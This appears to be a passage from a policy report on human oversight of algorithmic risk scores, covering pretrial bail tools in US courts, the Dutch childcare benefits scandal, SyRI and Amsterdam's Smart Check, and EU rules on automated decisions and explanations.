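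The score had some influence on the judge. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that the judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge could not see it and 75.5% when the judge could. The judge required cash bail about equally often either way, so the PSA seems to have changed which defendants had to pay.

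It is hard to tell whether these new choices were better, because nobody can see what a person on cash bail would have done without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues show how random assignment helps. A judge can make two mistakes about court appearances. One is to accept a signature from someone who then fails to appear, which the records show. The other is to demand cash from someone who would have appeared anyway. The number of these needless demands is

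(everyone who would have appeared on a signature bond) − (those who got one and did appear).

The first quantity is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same share of both groups, so it cancels out when we compare them. In the first-year data, the share who got a signature bond and appeared was 51.64% without the PSA and 51.05% with it, so needless demands for cash rose by about 0.59 percentage points. The share who got a signature bond and failed to appear rose from 23.12% to 23.31%, or 0.19 points. Total mistakes rose by about 0.8 points, far too small a change to distinguish from chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found in their own analysis that the PSA did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

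Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the tool's recommendations automatically would have produced more mistakes about missed court dates and violent crime than the judge made. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%, and the additional mistakes came largely from requiring bail from people who would have behaved well without it. The calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, so a county that feared crime much more than needless detention might still prefer the tool. The fault may also lie in what the county chose to recommend for each score, which it could change without changing the scores.

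Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, doubt that the trial shows what the PSA would do in regular use. The trial had only one judge, who saw the scores in half the cases. Someone who wants to treat all defendants consistently might give little weight to scores that are missing half the time. Raji and Liu argue that how a decision maker responds can depend on how many scores they see, how many of them signal high risk and how often they prove wrong. The Colorado child protection trial, in which teams did better with a score, involved a different decision and several people discussing each case, so the two results do not contradict each other.

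### Recommendations and blame in Kentucky

Before June 2011, Kentucky's judges could see whether a tool rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. A law that took effect that month required them to consider the rating and recommended no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. The calculation of risk stayed the same, so Albright could estimate how a recommendation affects judges' decisions beyond the effect of the prediction alone.

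Decisions without money bail became about 50% more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants, compared with the trend for high-risk ones. Some of this increase might have come from judges who had ignored the ratings until the law required them to look. Albright estimated that judges had already used the ratings in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, Albright estimated that the recommendation itself increased decisions without money bail by 30–40% among cases near the cut-off. Judges also became about 15 percentage points more lenient towards people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, even though their low risk was obvious without software.

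Albright argues that a recommendation protects the judge, who can share the blame with the tool's designers if a defendant commits a crime after release. The evidence fits this explanation, but the judges may simply have been deferring to a legislature that had told them what it wanted.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) provides some further support. It found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Public scrutiny made the judges follow the tool more often but did not make them better at using it, since there was little change in how many defendants missed court or reoffended.

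The effects of risk scores on judges' decisions often fade. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of the same Kentucky law found that it changed bail decisions considerably but increased releases only a little, and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) found that a new risk tool in Travis County, Texas, increased releases without a financial condition by 6.5% and reduced pretrial detention by 8.5%, but neither change lasted more than two months. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the effect of a sentencing tool in Virginia also faded. They conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on American courts, and they see little sign that judges rely on them too much.

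That conclusion is about averages, so judges might disregard most scores and still accept a few wrong ones too readily. They may also depart from a tool's advice selectively. In Virginia, judges gave Black defendants longer sentences relative to the tool's advice, which suggests that discretion reintroduced bias.

### Which judges improve on a score

A judge who often overrides a tool may have information the tool lacks, may be worse at predicting, or may just be stricter or more lenient than the tool's designers. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, separated judges' skill from their strictness using 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city, where the courts had assigned cases to 62 bail judges almost at random. The city's tool was similar to the PSA and recommended detention only for people with the highest score for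 new crime. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

The researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate:

effect of discretion = (misconduct rate among people the judge released) − (misconduct rate if the tool had released the same number).

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them (20%) miss court or are arrested again. If the judge had instead released the 80 with the lowest risk scores, and only 14 (17.5%) had missed court or been arrested again, the judge's discretion would have added 2.5 percentage points to the failure rate. Strictness can't explain the difference, because 80 people are released in both cases.

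The judge will have detained some of the 80 people the tool would release, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. But cases were assigned almost at random, so all the judges saw similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues could therefore look at how defendants' misconduct changed from strict judges to lenient ones, and extend the pattern to a hypothetical judge who released everyone below a given score.

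On average, judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they departed from it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to override.

The better judges had similar politics, demographics and years of experience to the rest, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the tool about as often and for similar-looking defendants, but differed in how they used facts that the tool left out. Weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warnings such as a threat to a witness. The weaker judges became more likely to detain unrelated low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence. In a survey,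 they put more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more on mental health, drug problems and ability to pay.

These results do not show that human judgement is poor in general. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything, so they had less chance to learn something new than a caseworker who phones a school. The law also required them to consider only the risk of misconduct. If a judge released a single mother out of sympathy and she then missed court, the release counts as a worse decision.

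Courts can't reliably limit overrides of the tool to the best judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them. Training looks more practical, since the researchers found specific facts that weaker judges misread.

Judges do worse in other comparisons than in the Dane County trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation in which a machine-learning model could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. Judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as people with a risk of 48%, apparently because they paid too much attention to the current charge. That model was more complex than the PSA, and the simulation did not include a county's cautious rules for turning scores into recommendations, so there is no single answer to whether judges or algorithms do better.

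### Experiments on errors and explanations

In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran an experiment in which people recruited online predicted what defendants would do. Those who saw a risk score predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the score alone. The score also affected their predictions about Black and white defendants differently. In another experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice.

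People in these studies generally could not tell good advice from bad. Green reviewed the research and found that people dismiss accurate predictions and rely on inaccurate ones. Automation bias can mean failing to act because the system gave no alert, or following its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Training reduces the problem but does not remove it. London police who used live facial recognition thought its matches were correct three times as often as they were.

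According to Green, several experiments found that explanations did not improve people's use of predictions and sometimes increased their trust in wrong ones. In one experiment, trust rose even though the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. In another, people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing its mistakes.

*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* describes how eight sitting state judges thought aloud while using Public Safety Assessment (PSA) recommendations with counterfactual explanations. At first the judges mistook the hypothetical facts in the explanations for real ones. Once they understood, they ignored the explanations because their job was to decide about the actual defendant. Eight judges are too few to support a general conclusion, but their objection makes sense. A counterfactual may help a claimant decide what to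 change, whereas a judge wants to know whether the prediction is right for the defendant.

Most of these experiments used online volunteers with invented or summarised cases. They show how easily people misuse advice, but are a poor guide to how often officials catch mistakes. A volunteer who sees only the facts that went into the score cannot discover that it left something out. Allegheny County's hotline staff seem to have noticed some errors by spotting such omissions. Judges also have more information than the volunteers, more distractions and more to lose. Researchers have run related experiments with Dutch civil servants, who are more like the people who use such systems.

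The experiments also mostly measured whether explanations improve predictions. But a defendant may need an explanation to show an appeal court, for example, that the tool counted the same conviction twice. An explanation could be essential for that even if it didn't make the judge more accurate.

Requiring judges to make a preliminary decision before they see the risk score may work better than adding explanations. Green cites experiments in which people did better when they followed this order with an algorithm's advice. A court could adopt this easily, and it would also leave a record of what the judge thought before seeing the score.

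### Whether overseers feel responsible

People who oversee a system may feel less responsible for its results if it leaves them little to decide. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 online participants watch videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten emergencies, participants had seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. An AI system ruled out some actions as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. The last emergency always ended in a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure.

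Participants with only one available action felt much less responsible than the others, and felt that they had known less and done less to cause the crash. Having two actions rather than six made no significant difference. Accuracy improved only when a single action remained. Participants could always refuse to act, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

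None of the participants was a trained overseer, and crashing an imaginary drone had no real consequences. The study also measured how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were. Still, the group with one action resembles Australia's aged care delegates, who can confirm a funding level but not change it. If an agency keeps a person in the process so that someone will take responsibility, it may not achieve even that when the person can only approve.

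### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green argues that policies on human oversight rely on abilities that people lack. Of the 41 policies he examined, 20 restrict decisions made by software alone, 14 emphasize human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. A perfunctory approval can satisfy the first kind of policy, and discretion often makes decisions worse. "Meaningful" involvement usually means that people can override the system, understand it and consider all other relevant factors. Green finds little evidence that these conditions improve results or that people can meet them.

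He also sees a contradiction in the overseer's job. Agencies adopt a model because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one. If an agency distrusts a model enough to want people to override it regularly, it should improve the model or stop using it.

Green's other main complaint is that oversight policies encourage blame-shifting, because leaders can take credit for a model's accuracy and blame the person overseeing it when it fails. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers for a bad investigation. So did the police chief, who had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers had been careless, but they had not chosen to buy the system.

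Albright's findings suggest that judges can also shift blame onto the recommendation. A judge can defend a bad release by citing the recommendation, while the county can defend the recommendation by saying the judge was free to ignore it. A victim, or a person wrongly jailed, may then find that nobody will answer for the decision.

### Testing oversight before adoption

Green wants agencies to justify a model before they use it, starting with a written report on whether it belongs in the decision at all. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the model was. For the others, the answer would depend on how much the decision needs individual judgement and how trustworthy the model is. Trustworthiness includes public access to the model's code and training data, a test that COMPAS would fail. Software could mostly decide when a decision needs little individual judgement and the model is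 trustworthy. People would decide alone when a decision needs a lot of judgement and the model is untrustworthy, and also in mixed cases unless research showed that the model helped them.

The agency would then have to show that the proposed oversight works by running experiments, first with laypeople and then with the officials who would use the model. It would also need a plan to monitor those officials afterwards. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Green's example is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission before they use surveillance technology.

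Several results do not fit Green's pessimism about overseers. The Dane County judge made fewer mistakes than following the tool's recommendations would have caused. A tenth of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city improved on their tool, and Allegheny County's staff caught some scores that were too low, as Green acknowledges. In Colorado, teams that saw a score seem to have protected children better than teams that did not. People can evidently oversee a model well in some places, which weakens Green's general claim about human ability. But nobody could have known which places without measuring, so the results also support his demand for evidence.

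They also expose problems with the tests he proposes. Laboratory experiments with volunteers would probably not have predicted Colorado's result, because it depended on teams discussing real families and on hospital visits months later. An agency would need permission for a limited trial in real cases before full approval. Such trials are slow, and even Dane County, which ran a randomised trial, did not wait for the final report before expanding its use of the PSA. It started giving judges the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody in January 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*), and the report came four years later (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*).

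Green's default also favours unaided officials, who never had to pass a test. If judges working alone jail many harmless people, delaying a better method harms those people. Green replies, correctly, that an agency that rejects a model can still pursue other reforms, but those reforms would need testing too.

Applied strictly, Green's scheme might even reduce human involvement. In the mid-Atlantic city, the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so bail seems to need little discretion, and most judges predicted that risk worse than the tool did. Both facts favour letting the tool decide. Green could answer that detention is too serious for that, or that its injustices would remain however accurate the tool became. Either answer would depend on what the state owes people before detaining them, which experiments on overrides cannot settle.

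Monitoring may be the most useful part of the proposal, because judges in Texas quickly returned to their old habits. A test at launch would have recorded a benefit that disappeared within two months. *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) advises the county to clarify its procedures for overriding the tool and to track how overrides affect decisions.

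## Childcare benefits and welfare checks in the Netherlands: reviewers without reasons

Between 2013 and 2019, software picked the childcare benefit claims that Dutch officials checked. Nobody told the officials why a claim had been picked, and they could not look up the reasons, whereas a judge who receives a Public Safety Assessment score can look up the nine facts behind it.

The tax authority's treatment of tens of thousands of families who claimed childcare benefits became a national scandal, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The algorithm that many summaries blame did discriminate, but it explains only part of the harm, because harsh repayment rules also ruined families it had never selected.

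Childcare benefit covers up to 96% of the cost of registered childcare for families on low incomes and a third for those on high incomes. The tax authority pays it in advance and works out the correct amount later, so a mistake in a claim can leave a family owing money. Paying in advance also attracts fraud. One criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The case strengthened a political push against fraud that had begun around 2011.

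### How the model picked claims

The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, described the model in its 2020 report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The tax authority trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect claims and kept adding new ones. The model used several dozen facts, such as the distance between a family's home and the nursery. Training produced a scorecard with points for each fact, and the points gave each claim a risk score between 0 and 1. Every month, before payments went out, the software scored new claims and changes to existing ones. Officials then reviewed the riskiest, which in principle included everything above 0.8.

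The model predicted whether a claim was incorrect, not whether it was fraudulent. A parent who had misjudged her working hours could therefore score as highly as one who had claimed for a child who did not exist. A parliamentary inquiry in 2024 criticised officials for confusing the risk of error with the risk of fraud.

When a claim got a high score, an official had to check it against the law before deciding it, usually by asking the family for documents. In the meantime, a family with a new claim got no money, while a family that had reported a change continued to receive the old amount. The official could see the claim but not which facts had raised its score, so it was hard to know what to look for or to notice that the software had flagged a family for a bad reason. Parents who asked what was wrong with their claims often got no answer either.

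Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the model a black box. That fairly describes what officials and parents could see, but the scorecard suggests that much of the opacity was avoidable. For any month's claims, the tax authority could have shown the reviewer how many points each fact had contributed. It is harder to say what would have happened if the model had never used a particular fact, because retraining without it would have changed the weights of the others. The tax authority also did not document any training before March 2016, and the government later could not recover the details behind the scores from 2014.

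### Nationality and the people selected

The risk score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. On the scorecard for May 2018, the two possible answers were nine points apart. The head of the benefits office said that not being Dutch raised the score but could not produce a high score by itself.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Foreign parents can receive the benefit if they live in the Netherlands legally, so knowing only whether an applicant is Dutch does little to show whether a claim is valid. The tax authority could have checked whether the applicant was Dutch, an EU citizen registered with a Dutch municipality, or someone else with a valid residence permit. That would have put everyone who met the residence rules in the same category.

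The data protection authority did not find enough evidence of racial discrimination. Amnesty International disagrees and calls the model racial profiling, arguing that nationality is part of ethnicity. The government replied that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor, which is hard to accept because citizenship changed the score. Some of Amnesty's evidence about officials' attitudes comes from outside the model. For example, after a fraud alert concerning 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials requested data on all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. In their own summary of the case, the officials found no link between nationality and abuse.

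In 2022 the government compared the families selected for childcare checks with everyone who received the benefit. The figures below come from *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* and cover 2015 to 2019.

| | Selected for review | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| No Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% |
| No partner | 77% | 14% |
| Applicant's average yearly income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Median age of citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years |

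On these figures, the model was about six times as likely to select a recipient without Dutch nationality as one with it, and about twenty times as likely to select a single parent as one with a partner. The table does not show how much of this came from the nationality question itself. The government points out that people on low incomes receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest repayments. But the tax authority used the age of the service number, shown in the last row, to estimate how long someone had been in the country, so this measure as well as nationality could make a recent immigrant more likely to be selected.

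The tax authority dropped nationality from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer improved the predictions. This seems to have made little difference to who scored highly. In one month of 2019, 21% of the thousand highest-scoring applicants had no Dutch nationality, compared with 4.5% of the rest. An agency cannot assume that a model treats groups alike just because the most obvious variable has been removed.

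The training examples may also have carried old prejudices into the model. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school whose software, in the 1980s, learned from past admissions and reproduced the selectors' bias against women and immigrants. If Dutch officials had looked harder for errors in foreigners' claims, they would have found more of them, and the model would have learned to send them more such claims. The 2022 analysis recommended random samples and control groups for future models, which would show how many errors there are in claims that a model rates as low-risk.

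### How much of the scandal the model caused

Under the law, small mistakes could lead to large debts. A parent who had forgotten to sign a contract or had not paid all of her own share of the nursery's fees could lose the whole benefit. If a family received €12,000 in a year and was €300 short on its own share, the tax authority could demand all €12,000 back. Under a proportionate rule, the family might have had to repay only a few hundred euros. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

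Debt collection made things worse. If parents whom officials had labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, the tax authority assumed without checking that they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and denied them the right to repay in instalments. Officials also had a reason to reclaim as much as possible, because the recovered money had to cover the cost of fighting fraud. Some families lost their homes, and others broke up.

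Many families came under suspicion by routes other than the model. A separate team investigated childcare providers suspected of organising fraud, along with the parents who used them. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families. The tax authority also kept a blacklist of about 270,000 suspected fraudsters, which other officials could consult. The group investigations were not entirely independent of the model, because staff who helped to start them received its scores.

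The model selected nearly 93,000 claims for childcare or rent benefit, about 26,000 of them for childcare. Officials cut or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of cases. These figures come from the benefits office's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). It also found that about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people selected were recognised victims of the scandal. By early 2025 the government had recognised around 40,000 parents as victims, so the model had selected roughly one in seven of them.

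The benefits office also tested whether officials treated claims the model had selected more harshly than other claims. For childcare, it compared the model's selections with claims that officials had checked because the benefit was unusually large.

| Childcare claims in the sample | Picked by the model | Picked for a large benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Official asked for documents | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 |
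| Family gave no reply or an incomplete one | 221 of 448 | 197 of 499 |
| Official then sent a reminder | 71 of 221 (32%) | 14 of 197 (7%) |

When officials sent no reminder, they went straight to cutting or stopping the benefit. Families the model had picked were therefore treated slightly better at this stage, though most of those who failed to reply in full still got no reminder. The study found no sign that officials were harsher with the model's picks overall. The study was internal, although two outside professors checked its design and results. It did not assess whether the decisions were right, so it shows only that the model's picks were treated much like other families under suspicion.

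The law and the collection policy largely determined how much harm a mistake did, while the model influenced which families officials checked. Using the model therefore, in effect, traded off harm to some families against harm to others. *AI in Public Decision-Making* (De Fine Licht and Folland, 2025) uses the scandal to illustrate a method for weighing harms, in which a harm counts for less if it would have happened anyway. Without the model, officials would probably have checked other families under the same rules, so the total harm might have been similar. But that does not excuse the harm to a single mother whose claim they would otherwise have left alone.

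The 2024 parliamentary inquiry faulted the model itself for using statistically irrelevant indicators, not correcting for bias, and violating the rights to equal treatment and privacy. The benefits office had permanently stopped using the model in July 2020. That December, an earlier parliamentary committee concluded that the families had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned a month later. The Dutch technology magazine Computable reported that the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million in December 2021 over the processing of nationality.

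The government promised every wrongly accused parent at least €30,000. By June 2021, 42,000 people had come forward and 19,000 had received the money. About 69,000 had applied by early 2025. Amnesty International objected in 2021 that the scheme offered no separate remedy for discrimination. At the end of 2024, the government had still not decided whether to compensate people for having been selected by the model.

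### Whether reviewers trust software too much

Officials cut or stopped most of the benefits they reviewed, but this does not prove that they trusted the software blindly. The claims may have contained many errors, or the rules may have left officials little choice. An experiment can test for blind trust more directly by giving people the same advice from different sources. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three such experiments in the Netherlands and published them in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*.

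Participants had to decide which of several teachers should not have their contract renewed. They saw a prediction of how well each teacher would perform, along with other information that pointed towards a different choice. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. If people were especially prone to defer to software, they would have followed the algorithm more often than the expert.

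| Experiment | Followed an algorithm more than a human expert? | Followed advice more when it matched a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|
| First, 605 people | No | Not tested |
| Second, 904 people | No | Yes |
| Third, 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

In the second experiment, the researchers also varied whether the teacher with the worst prediction had a Dutch name or one that suggested a minority background. Participants were more likely to follow the advice when it counted against the minority teacher, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. This happened whether the advice came from a human or an algorithm, so the software was not the source of the prejudice. But selective adherence makes human review less of a safeguard, because a reviewer may let through mistakes that harm a minority while correcting those that harm the majority.

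The civil servants showed no such pattern. The researchers ran this experiment shortly after the childcare scandal, and they suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the sample and the timing changed together, so the experiment cannot separate the scandal's effect from other differences between civil servants and the earlier participants. Some civil servants may also have guessed what the study was about. The result also cannot show how officials behaved between 2013 and 2019, before most of them had heard of the problem.

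The finding on automation bias is also limited. People who trust an algorithm no more than an expert may still trust both too much. And because the decision about teachers was imaginary, participants had little reason to shift blame onto the software, as Kentucky's judges may have done with bail recommendations.

Selective adherence was possible in the benefits office. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that reviewers looked at applicants' nationality, because it affects the right to benefit, but could not see whether it had raised the risk score. The benefits office's later study found no mention of nationality in the case files it sampled. That is mildly reassuring, though an official influenced by nationality would be unlikely to write it down.

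### The SyRI judgment

A few months before the tax authority abandoned its model, a court ruled on System Risk Indication (SyRI), another secret Dutch system for finding fraud. SyRI linked records that separate public bodies held about the same person. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, debts and benefits. Public bodies could request a project, usually for a particular neighbourhood. One organisation linked the records under pseudonyms and ran them through a risk model. The social affairs ministry's inspectorate then analysed the flagged people and could issue a "risk report" on them, which meant they were worth investigating.

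Civil-rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued the state. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague found that the law violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that preventing benefit fraud was a good reason to interfere with this right. But the law also had to balance that aim fairly against the intrusion, with enough safeguards for the people whose records the government searched.

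The state refused to reveal the risk model or its indicators because it feared that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. It told the court that SyRI used a fairly simple decision tree and did not learn for itself, but the judges could not check this. The law did not specify which facts could make someone a risk, or require the government to tell people that it had issued a risk report on them. People could hardly challenge a report they did not know about. The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, so there was a danger that it linked poverty or an immigrant background with fraud, and nobody outside the government could test whether it did.

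For these reasons the court held that SyRI was not transparent or verifiable enough, and it declared that the relevant part of the law had no binding effect. The government did not appeal. The judgment did not forbid governments to link records or use risk models. It also did not depend on SyRI being complex, because secrecy alone had made the system opaque. The law failed even though human analysts reviewed the results before anyone became the subject of a risk report, because the court and the public could not check what the analysts were relying on.

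Risk profiling continued elsewhere after the ruling. Amnesty International (2026) describes its use in Danish benefit investigations and French residence permit applications, as well as in the Netherlands.

### Amsterdam tries the recommended remedies

Amsterdam set out to build a system without these faults. Its caseworkers already chose which new welfare applications needed closer investigation, and the city hoped that a model called Smart Check would improve the selection so that fewer honest applicants were investigated. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the project in 2025.

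Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model that learns a separate pattern for each fact and adds up the results. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts, such as a person's assets and whether they had received benefits before, but not nationality, gender or age. A high score could lead only to an investigation, and people made the decision about the benefit.

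The city also consulted people on welfare, which appears to be rare. For *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions*, Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 people who worked on algorithms in the Dutch public sector, mostly in social security. They found that citizens were not involved at any stage of a system's life. Developers often ended up giving policy advice without the necessary expertise, and the staff who used the systems often could not interpret the systems' limits.

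Amsterdam's advisory council of welfare recipients and their advocates opposed Smart Check. Some members objected to treating people who needed help as suspects, and more accurate predictions would not have resolved that objection. The city had consulted the council but had not given it the power to stop the project, and it went ahead despite the opposition.

Bias testing had more effect. The city compared how often the model flagged people from different groups when nothing was wrong with their applications. The first version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often, even though it did not use nationality. In response, the developers reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence over what the model learned. In tests on old cases, the difference then largely disappeared.

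From April to July 2023 the city tried the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. Part of this may have been chance, because a pilot of this size contains few wrongly flagged people in each group. New applicants may also have differed from those in the old investigations. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so the training data contained little information about the people they had not chosen.

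Smart Check also failed at its main task. It flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that deserved an investigation. More of the honest applicants would therefore have had to hand over bank statements and answer questions. The city ended the project in November 2023.

The model's interpretability did not prevent any of this. The developers could read every weight and still did not foresee whom the model would wrongly flag among new applicants, much as the readable weights of the British liver score did not reveal its mistake about cancer patients. Keeping human investigators meant that nobody could lose their benefit automatically because of a bad score, but people still had to go through the investigation. The pilot exposed the problems because the city compared the model with its caseworkers, and the city was willing to stop when the results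 were poor. The tax authority, by contrast, ran its childcare model for more than six years without a control group.

Amsterdam's caseworkers again choose whom to investigate. A caseworker can at least give a reason for picking an application, but that reason may be a prejudice. The city could find out only by testing the caseworkers' choices as thoroughly as it tested Smart Check.

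## Legal duties to explain and to involve a person: the European Union, Britain and Canada

Amsterdam chose to compare Smart Check with its caseworkers. Claimants whose agencies make no such effort must rely on enforceable rights, and in Europe those rights have long depended on whether a person made the decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces this idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from assessing anyone's behaviour by automated processing alone. A European directive extended it to other decisions in 1995. Its current form is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018. Canada's federal government instead ties its duties to how much harm a decision could do, so whether an official made the decision matters less there.

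### Decisions that no person takes

Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit easily counts as such an effect. The article applies whether the software uses a learned model or hand-written rules.

Such decisions are unlawful unless a contract requires them, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national legislation authorises them. A public agency will usually need to rely on legislation, because someone who depends on a benefit can hardly refuse consent freely. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use health, ethnicity and other sensitive data, which matters for disability benefits.

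Even when an exception applies, the person can give her point of view, contest the result and have a human intervene. Under Article 15 she can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the agency refuses, she can go to court or complain to the national data protection authority, which can order the agency to comply. Police and criminal courts follow a separate directive, which would cover a European version of COMPAS.

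An agency cannot avoid Article 22 just by having someone approve every result. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017 require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Australia's aged care delegates would fail this test because they lack the authority to raise a funding level they think is too low.

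### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA, a German company, scores how likely people are to repay a loan. Banks buy the scores and decide for themselves whether to lend. An applicant wanted SCHUFA to explain a score and erase it, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. On a narrow reading of Article 22, SCHUFA would owe no explanation because the bank had made the decision. The bank could not explain the score either, since it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

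The CJEU (2023) closed this gap by holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

The ruling could matter to governments because public bodies share scores too. Suppose a national agency sends fraud scores to city councils, and the councils refuse payments to nearly everyone who scores above 0.8. The agency would probably be making automated decisions, even though the councils issue the refusals. The argument would be weaker if the councils often paid people despite high scores, much as hotline staff in Allegheny County often disregard the scores they receive. The CJEU did not set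 a percentage at which reliance counts as strong.

The law is less clear when one agency produces the score and its own official signs the decision. The CJEU was worried about two organisations that could each say the other was responsible. Within a single agency, the claimant would probably have to show that the official's review was a formality.

### What the explanation has to contain

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's software had rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and the information it sent suggested that her credit was good.

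An expert appointed by a Vienna court listed what she would need to understand the score:

- the personal data behind each factor
- the formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data would have received the same value.

The expert also wanted her to see scores that the company had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

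The CJEU did not adopt this list, but held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", clearly enough for the customer to understand which of her data it had used. A formula alone or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A model's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it. The Austrian court could accept a counterfactual explanation as sufficient, which would tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

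The right covers both levels of explanation, since the person can ask how the mechanism works and why it produced her result. Its main purpose is to let her contest the decision. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), accordingly mentions understanding and challenging the decision together.

An agency with an interpretable model can meet this standard fairly easily. An agency with a complex model might send an approximation, such as one produced by LIME, but a claimant could object that the approximation describes a simpler model than the one the agency applied. The judgment does not settle whether that objection would succeed. A counterfactual explanation avoids the problem because the agency can test it on the model itself.

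The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change.

### The AI Act and its delayed dates

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits. The dates below apply to new systems.

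| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | The system's provider | A design that lets people understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | The agency using it | Overseers with competence, training and authority; notice to the people affected; logs kept for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
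| 27 | Public bodies and some companies | An assessment before first use of who might suffer harm, how people will oversee the system and how complaints will work | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | The agency using it | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, on paper |

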